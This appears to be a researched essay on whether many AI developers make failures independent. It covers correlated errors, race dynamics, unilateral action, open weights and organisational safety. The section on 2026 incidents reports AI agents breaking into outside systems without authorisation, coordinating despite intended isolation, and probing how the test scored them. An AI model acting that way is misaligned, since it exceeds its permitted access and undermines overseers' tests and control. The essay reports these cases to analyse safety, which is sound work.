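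Nobody outside a company can observe those processes directly, so Tieman and Markou inferred the differences from text. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how well a compression program could shrink the answers. Such programs save space by reusing patterns, so two texts with many patterns in common take up little extra room when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

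distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately, their distance is 0.8 if they compress to 800 bytes together and 0.4 if they compress to 600. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the texts and measured again so they could remove the part of the distance that came only from which characters the models used.

A comparison of all 703 pairs of models on ten families of unrelated test questions found that pairs whose writing differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers in all ten families, after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning. A score for shared errors, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict fewer shared errors, since the score was about 0.14 both for the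 pairs closest in meaning and for those furthest apart.

Models that were further apart on the corrected measure tended to share fewer failures, but the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Without the correction, more distant models shared slightly more failures. Nobody has yet shown that a system built from distant models is safer. Still, the method needs no access to a model's weights or training data, so a regulator could use it to check whether two suppliers' models give independent judgments.

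### Do the same forecasts go wrong?

Safety decisions often depend on predictions, which exam questions don't test. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 already settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models work as "a single oracle with noise".

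That conclusion is too strong, because forecasters' errors on a question are all measured against the same outcome, which makes them correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the questions turn out yes, and each forecaster picks a number between 0 and 1 at random. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of about 0.083, so any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75. Random guessers' errors would be almost as correlated as the three models' were. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is somewhat better evidence of a shared bias.

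The correlation between the same companies' models can vary widely with the measure used. In Spiro's data, the errors of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while correlations within a cluster of eight other models averaged 0.90.

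Spiro also asked whether the models' errors had spread to people. Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open in both periods. The crowd moved towards the models' later answers, but it also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule out an influence. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually good, with about half the error score of the best model, and probably have less reason than most people to defer to a chatbot.

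The last part of the study suggests that human biases influenced the models rather than the reverse. Even before ChatGPT, the crowd tended to be more biased on the topics where the models were more biased, with a correlation of 0.87. This would make sense if the models had learned human biases from human writing. The correlation disappeared afterwards, but that may be chance, since the study compared only five topics.

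### Where the similarity comes from

If models absorb the biases of their training text, companies that train on much the same public internet will tend to produce models with similar biases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that companies may fine-tune a common base model or train on another model's outputs, and that they evaluate their models with the same tests. Most large language models also use the same type of neural network, the transformer. The studies can't show how much each cause contributes.

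Companies also copy one another's ways of turning a raw model into a helpful assistant. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick a word, and 27 of them chose "serendipity" at least once in four tries. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 94% of the time. Models from several companies have also changed in the same direction. Early ones agreed more readily when a user ended a statement with "right?", and later ones agreed less readily.

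Methods spread between AI companies when people change jobs, as well as through published papers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and brought what they had learned with them. A contractor that labels data or runs tests for several companies could also influence how their models behave, though sharing a data centre doesn't make two models give the same wrong answers.

Customers compare models on the same leaderboards, so a company that trains its model in an unusual way risks a lower score. The pressure to top a leaderboard could lead developers to choose the same design, as the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model each chose the same hiring algorithm.

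These pressures haven't removed every difference between companies. Parikh tested 38 models in short scenes where a user pressed them to say or do something wrong. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings and warn of consequences, Google's cited their own rules at three times the average rate, and OpenAI's gave fewer warnings than most. In another test, users insisted on something that contradicted the documentation a coding agent had been given. Claude Code never silently went along with the user in six replies, while OpenAI's Codex did every time. Six replies is a very small sample, but the contrast is more directly relevant to safety than the choice of "oak".

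### Four companies, one kind of incident

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all reached external computer systems without authorisation during tests. These incidents resemble the failures that worry safety researchers more closely than wrong exam answers do.

In the best documented case, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. METR, a research group that studies what AI systems can do, described their behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Counting each agent as an independent safeguard would have greatly overstated how many independent safeguards there were.

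On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the following weeks.

Four incidents at four companies don't prove that the companies share a flaw. Several companies were testing much more capable agents at about the same time, and containing those agents may have been hard for everyone. If each company had an independent 20% chance of such an incident in a year, all four would have one only 0.16% of the time. If the difficulty of containing the new agents raised each company's chance to 80%, all four would have one 41% of the time without any further connection between them. A list of companies that had incidents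 also leaves out any that ran similar tests safely.

The Meta and Google cases also involved the same evaluation contractor. If a fault in the contractor's test set-up caused both incidents, two rivals relied on the same safeguard and it failed for both. Comparing their models would not have revealed the problem. The contractor's involvement doesn't prove it was at fault, though, since models with similar tendencies might have behaved the same way in another organization's test. Sharing a contractor also has an advantage, because the contractor can apply what it learns from one client's incident to the next client's test, while competitors may be slow to share such lessons with each other.

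Hugging Face, the victim in the OpenAI case, disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out. Ashioya expects rivals to expose each other's failures, but here the victim reported the attack before any rival did. Outside evaluators helped later, mainly by explaining what had happened. METR's report, published in late August, found that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test would score them. That finding is useful to any company that scores agents in a similar way.

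Competitors can't easily detect this kind of failure because they can't see one another's private tests, but they can learn from public disclosures. Anthropic made its announcement ten days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI's incident may have prompted Anthropic to search its records, although the dates alone don't show that.

### Which differences would add protection

Having several similar companies protects customers well against trouble at any one of them, such as an outage or a bad update, and partly against ordinary mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three versions of a program, all written by AI agents, cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently.

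Adding another similar company does little to protect against a blind spot that all the models share. In the earlier example, all three models fail on the same 5.8% of problems, and a fourth of the same kind lowers this only to about 5.2%. If the fourth were instead a different method that was wrong half the time, but whose errors were unrelated to the models' errors, all four would fail together on only 2.9% of problems. The less accurate method would therefore help far more than another good model, provided that somebody can recognise the right answer when it appears.

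For AI safety, such a method might be inspecting a model's internal workings, or using an ordinary program to enforce a fixed limit on what an agent can reach, whatever the agent intends. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that any AI model used as a checker is vulnerable to some of the same tricks and corrupted data as the model it checks, even when the two come from different companies. The Gradient Institute (2026), a research organisation, warns that a supervisor can therefore mistake approval from several AI agents for confirmation that the work is sound, when the agents share the same weakness.

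Differences in position can be as useful as differences in method. Hugging Face could discover that somebody had broken in without a better theory of AI, because it had its own records and a strong reason to check them. An evaluator would have some of the same advantages if it had its own test environment and its income didn't depend on the company it was testing.

Competition alone may not make companies fail in different ways. A new method often works worse than the established one at first, and a company that adopts it takes on that disadvantage alone, while everyone benefits from having an independent check. Governments, insurers or groups of companies may therefore have to fund approaches that the market leaders have no reason to try.

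## Competition as a source of danger: races, unilateral acts and proliferation

The earlier calculation gave each of four labs a 10% chance of failure, however many rivals it had, but rivalry can raise that chance. A lab that fears coming second has a reason to take less care, so a new competitor may increase the risk at all the existing labs.

### How a race erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

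score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. If µ is close to 0, teams can win only by being reckless, and they take no precautions at all.

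Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

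with s never above 1. Unless the teams are already completely safe, doubling their number halves their safety.

If every team knows every other team's capability, safety depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so its expected payoff is also about s − Δ. Staying second is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore stays second only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow margin can take few precautions without being overtaken.

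In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the bigger risks. With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% | 18.8% | 44.4% |
| Everybody's | 41.7% | 67.2% | 22.9% | 45.2% |

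Lower enmity never increases the risk in this model. Adding teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, two teams cause a disaster 3% of the time and five teams only 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the conditions. Full knowledge can be safer when capability matters little relative to risk-taking and the teams have little enmity towards each other. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were then close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. AI companies now compare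 their models on public leaderboards, and none of the big American labs is far ahead of all the others in computing power. That resembles the model's case of full knowledge and a small lead, where the leader has little room for caution. This complicates the pluralist case for more openness, because information that helps rivals find each other's mistakes also shows them how close the race is.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, that nobody can contain a disaster, and that precautions always cost speed. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on LessWrong, doubted the last assumption because developers need their AI to be safe in some respects for it to work. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator. If a regulator could measure each team's safety level, s, and enforce a minimum of 0.95, the chance of disaster would be at most 5% with any number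 of teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but a legal minimum would reduce the risk without a merger. Measuring s would be hard, though, because safety tests can miss dangerous behaviour.

### Is it in anyone's interest to race?

Some people accept that racing is dangerous and still think their own country should do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the reasoning. Whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) may gain enough of an advantage to dominate everyone else. Each side then faces a prisoner's dilemma. In each pair of numbers below, A's payoff comes first:

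| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could each have had by holding back. Any other payoffs ranked in the same order would give the same result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this table leaves out dangers that racing also creates for the winner. A misaligned AI could take over, or whoever controls an obedient one could misuse it. A state that expects to lose might start a war to prevent its rival from winning. Rapid changes could weaken society until it collapses, or competition could push people to hand one decision after another to machines. These five dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest.

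Suppose these dangers lower both sides' payoffs by 1.5 whenever either side races. Racing alone now gives A 2.5, less than the 3 it gets if both hold back. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, since it gets 0.5 instead of −1.5. With these invented numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that B will too.

The argument therefore replaces the dilemma with a problem of trust, which is easier to solve because inspections and credible threats can make trust reasonable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that each side can influence what the other does. They also question whether the winner could dominate.

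This reply does not address one argument for racing, which is that safety researchers may learn more from advanced models than from weaker ones, so slowing AI development could also slow their work. Exempting safety research from a slowdown would partly avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide which research counts.

### Companies try to slow down

Anthropic's original answer to racing was to get companies to compete on safety, which its chief executive, Amodei, calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote in September 2026 that this was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and the industry would regulate the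 pace of AI together, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei's rivals Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk agreed with him. President Trump was sceptical, and Jensen Huang disagreed. Huang runs the chip company Nvidia, so he has an obvious interest in labs continuing to buy chips.

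Endorsing a slower pace costs nothing, so what the companies did is better evidence. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says the pause came at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

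The November delay was a change of approach for Anthropic because it does not depend on rivals slowing down too. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company's first pledge to slow down, which the blog criticised in June, applied only if every rival did the same. A pledge like that lets any one competitor keep the race going.

The race model suggests why a company might slow down alone: if it is ahead, it can give up some of its lead for safety. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If he is right, Anthropic acted as the race model predicts for a team with a comfortable lead. This is little evidence of what the company would do if it were behind.

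Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original date. Anthropic had already told investors in its October stock market listing documents that it had chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month. The blog accepts that there probably was some delay, since lying to investors carries legal risks. But new products kept arriving, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued inside Anthropic and will make up for part of the delay. The pauses therefore show that companies can give up some speed for safety, but not that they would do so for long.

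A more basic problem with the race to the top is that Anthropic builds some of the most advanced models itself, which Zvi argues encourages its rivals to race for capability as well as safety. He makes this argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blog post responding to the November announcement, and thinks a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei's account of how the strategy works fits this objection. When someone chooses Anthropic over another employer because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the other employer why, and he says that employer then becomes more interested in the practice. Recruits may care about safety whether a company is ahead or a little behind. If recruits and customers reward precautions, safety can help a company compete instead of holding it back, but they can reward only the precautions they know about.

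### Slowing rivals without merging them

Both companies now say that voluntary restraint isn't enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would check the models, and regulators could block dangerous training or releases. Like bank supervisors, evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except in safety work. A company whose model passed certain capability thresholds could not continue without matching improvements in safety.

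Amodei argues that compliance must be compulsory because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. His argument treats AI safety as a weakest-link problem, and his remedy does not require merging the companies.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want to limit how far superintelligent AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had suitable safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies don't lose out to competitors by taking time over safety. But UA.News points out that the proposal doesn't specify the government's role or any penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI suggests comparing models by how well they predict text, but its chief scientist admits that labs calculate this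 differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

A law might also remove the risk that a court would treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

Critics suspect the leading companies want rules that keep others out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators, and a bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress drew similar criticism when a draft leaked in October 2026. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI regulation in public and distrust the industry. His reply is reasonable for now, but capture could still happen later, when fewer people are paying attention. Amodei would let regulators decide which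 companies count as frontier companies, so start-ups can't yet know what the law would cost them.

Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so an American law would not be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. They disagree partly about how likely the other side is to hold back in return, the same question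 that decided the adjusted prisoner's dilemma.

### One optimist is enough

People who aren't competing and want only what is best for everyone can still act rashly as a group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations where any one of several people can take a step that affects them all. Each person estimates whether the step would do good, and some estimates are too high. If each person acts on their own estimate, someone will take the step whenever the most optimistic person thinks it would do good, even if everyone else disagrees.

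Suppose ten actors each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful act safe. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. As the group grows, the most optimistic estimate of the act's safety becomes less accurate, unlike the majority vote in the jury theorem.

For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner there, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two imported because he thought a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

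Bostrom and colleagues offer three remedies. The first is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail if they still disagree or if the evidence is dangerous to share.

The second is for each person to allow for the curse privately. They should ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, since that is when their own decision matters. In the paper's example, one of four potential actors should go ahead only if their estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. With two potential actors, an estimate about half that size is enough.

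The third remedy is for actors to defer to the group in what they do, even if they still disagree with it. They can follow existing laws, hold a vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine how a vote would go. In the example with ten actors, requiring the agreement of one other actor would cut the risk from 40% to about 9%, and requiring a majority would cut it to about 3 in a million. As with Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers, the choice of rule makes no difference if the actors all make the same mistakes.

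The curse also applies when any one actor can block a beneficial act. If each of ten actors has a 5% chance of wrongly opposing it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will block it. Giving every institution a veto is therefore not a general solution to rash action. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. An international slowdown that required every country's consent would have the same weakness.

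Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit that it isn't clear whether following the principle would have improved history, because much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this admission in defence of acting alone.

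Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that unilateral action may once have helped because people deferred too much to authority, which scientists now do less. Both replies are plausible, but neither is strong evidence. The case for conformity is much stronger for acts that nobody can undo, such as Austin's release of rabbits, than for acts like Ellsberg's leak, which critics could still answer afterwards.

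### If one person could destroy a city

The unilateralist's curse can be dangerous even with only a few actors. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers what would happen if millions of people had the power to cause a catastrophe. Making a nuclear bomb requires rare materials that are hard to produce. If it had required only glass, metal and a battery, somebody would eventually have discovered the method, and neither secrecy nor a ban on glass would have protected cities for long.

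Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless at least one of three current conditions changes: governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have varied motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

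Changing people's motives would help little if a technology of mass destruction were cheap and easy to use. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because we have so little idea how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe. If the number needed could lie anywhere across a ten-thousandfold range, with each tenfold step equally likely, halving the number of attackers would have only about a 7.5% chance of preventing one.

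That leaves much stronger policing and global government. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's output. Policing individuals wouldn't stop governments from attacking one another, so preventing some dangers would also require an institution that could overrule states.

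Bostrom admits that these powers could protect a dictatorship or suppress unpopular ways of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Ashioya similarly fears that a single worldview could become global infrastructure. Bostrom doesn't weigh these risks against the benefits in his paper. He argues only that the hypothesis is a reason to want more control, and that how strong a reason it is depends on how likely the hypothesis is. Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on that probability, so the argument can't settle how much surveillance to accept.

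In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and he warns against relying too much on governance.

Another objection to Bostrom's image of drawing technologies blindly from an urn is that inventors can often see danger coming and avoid it. Bostrom partly agrees, and recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. But if attack is permanently easier than defence, this only delays the danger.

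Bostrom argues against waiting for a specific threat before building a surveillance system. Waiting would be less intrusive, but he says the system would take years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, though he concedes that having it ready could itself make oppression more likely. More targeted controls avoid much of this danger. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine.

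### Who should have open models?

Releasing a model's weights is a unilateral act that nobody can undo. If ten labs have equally dangerous models, the most optimistic one can make its model available to everyone. Open-weight models also limit what a slowdown can achieve. If open-weight developers kept working while the closed labs delayed for six weeks, the four-month gap between the best open and closed models could shrink by about a third.

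Supporters of open models think that spreading them makes the world safer. One of them, the computer scientist and science fiction author Ramez Naam, compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons in a November 2026 interview (Naam 2026, in *Plural AI*). His family left a dictatorship in Egypt when he was three, and he considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI argued that printing could spread serious evils and that the Church therefore had to control the presses. Naam thinks the pope had reason to fear for the Church, but not for the world.

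Millions of people run websites, hospital networks and other systems that attackers might target, and Naam thinks wide access to AI is the best way to help them find and fix weaknesses in those systems. If only a few companies had the best tools, everyone else would have to rely on them for protection. Naam adds that many attackers now use closed commercial models whose safeguards they have bypassed, so keeping weights secret doesn't keep a model's abilities away from criminals.

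Naam expects software to favour defenders in the long run, but he thinks break-ins will get worse first because attackers adopt new tools more quickly. For example, an open model built the Firefox attacks described earlier from fixes that users didn't yet have. Early access for defenders might shorten this dangerous period, and a general release could follow once they had installed the fixes. This would be a compromise between Naam's position and his opponents', though the lab or a regulator would still have to decide who counts as a defender.

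Naam also thinks competition among several closed companies is much less risky than having a single lab, and that open models add further protection. He would like developers to use one another's AIs to check each other, although this would miss errors that all the models share.

Naam says he would reconsider if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction. This is central to his dispute with Bostrom, because Naam expects many capable defenders to repair the damage that some users cause, whereas no repair is possible in Bostrom's worst cases. But Naam's condition doesn't cover a model that helps one person make a deadly pathogen. That model would not pose an extinction risk by itself, yet the pathogen could still kill millions, and defenders can't send everyone a vaccine as quickly as a software fix.

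Opponents of open weights need to show that restricting the model is the best way to prevent such harm. Where an attacker needs scarce materials, governments can control the materials instead. If a few monitored companies made all synthetic DNA, they could refuse a dangerous order no matter which model helped design it. Cyberattacks have no such bottleneck, because anyone with a computer and the model has most of what an attack requires.

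## Does concentrated expertise make dangerous technology safer?

Keeping a dangerous capability in a few organisations protects people only if those organisations can avoid accidents of their own. Advocates of concentration expect them to, because scarce experts achieve more when they work together. Researchers have studied that idea in nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and spacecraft for more than forty years and still disagree about it.

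### Can a good organisation prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that technologies with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will produce serious accidents however skilled their operators are. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last, with so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. A nuclear power station has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled and a dam is tightly coupled but simple.

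Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted.

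Perrow thought that more expertise at the centre couldn't solve this problem. Complex systems need people on site who are free to work out what is happening, while tightly coupled ones need drilled responses under central control. He doubted that any organisation could provide both.

*Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) described three organisations that seemed to run dangerous technology safely: American air traffic control, the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity company with its own nuclear plant. All three were far more reliable than theories of organisation predicted. On a carrier, orders normally follow rank, but when aircraft are landing, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing by reporting an obstruction.

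According to an extract in Remembered Sky's *Part 1*, the carriers also did very well with young, mostly inexperienced crews and with half of the officers leaving each year. So their safety can't have depended mainly on having many veterans. The crews trained constantly for a task they repeated thousands of times, whereas an AI lab replaces its main system every few months. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Good organisation explains only part of that improvement, because the Navy also had fewer aircraft by 2015 and had redesigned its carriers' decks.

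In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the record of American nuclear weapons. The military had to ensure that the weapons would always work when ordered and never go off otherwise. It had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, so if high-reliability theory applied anywhere, it should have applied there.

The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found many near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

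Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. But in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he credits the military with "more success than we should have reasonably expected" and attributes the problems to the limits of organisations rather than to incompetence. A defender of high-reliability theory could reply that someone stopped the fighters.

The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, but that record can't settle the dispute. If the chance of such an explosion had been 1% each year since 1945, the country would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At the same rate, it would have a 63% chance of at least one in the next century. Rowan (2015) asks in *A Perfect Record* whether this record can hold.

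Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both theories, partly because reliability and safety are different things. A reliable part does what its designers specified, but the specification can be dangerous. In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software treated a jolt in the legs as a landing and shut off the engines, as its instructions required. Similarly, an AI model could pursue a harmful goal without malfunctioning.

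### What backups do to the people who rely on them

If mistakes are inevitable, an organisation can still set up ways to catch them. The political scientist Martin Landau opened his 1969 article on redundancy with the example of a pilot who landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because other parts of the aircraft could do some of the rudder's work. Landau thought government agencies needed overlapping parts too, although reformers usually treat overlap as waste. In an extract in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he says that an organisation with the bare minimum of parts can't detect its own errors.

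Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, argue that pursuing efficiency makes disaster more likely. For example, the car maker Chrysler stopped keeping a stock of parts to save money, and a strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. Landau and Chisholm want independent experts to look for ways a plan could fail before anyone carries it out, and then want backups added where one failure could make the whole programme fail.

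Sagan made three objections to redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when the United States was hurrying to put more guards at its nuclear sites.

First, an extra part can cause a failure that the others share. The extracts in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* include his example of a passenger jet on which 40% of engine failures, such as explosions, destroy the other engines too. Suppose each engine fails with probability p and the aircraft can fly on one. With n engines,

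P(crash) = 1 − (1 − 0.4p)^n + (0.6p)^n

The term (0.6p)^n is the chance that every engine stops without damaging the others. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one engine destroys them all. If p were 10%, far higher than for any real engine, the chance of a crash would be 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. One failure can also disable other kinds of backup. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart and cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's controls, and more than 100 people died.

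Second, people may take less care if they know others are checking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suggests that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed that year, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman studies how people use technology, and this explanation is a guess.

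The strength of this effect matters a great deal, and Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that nobody has published data on it. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with models in which each extra guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The whole force's effectiveness is then:

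| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% |

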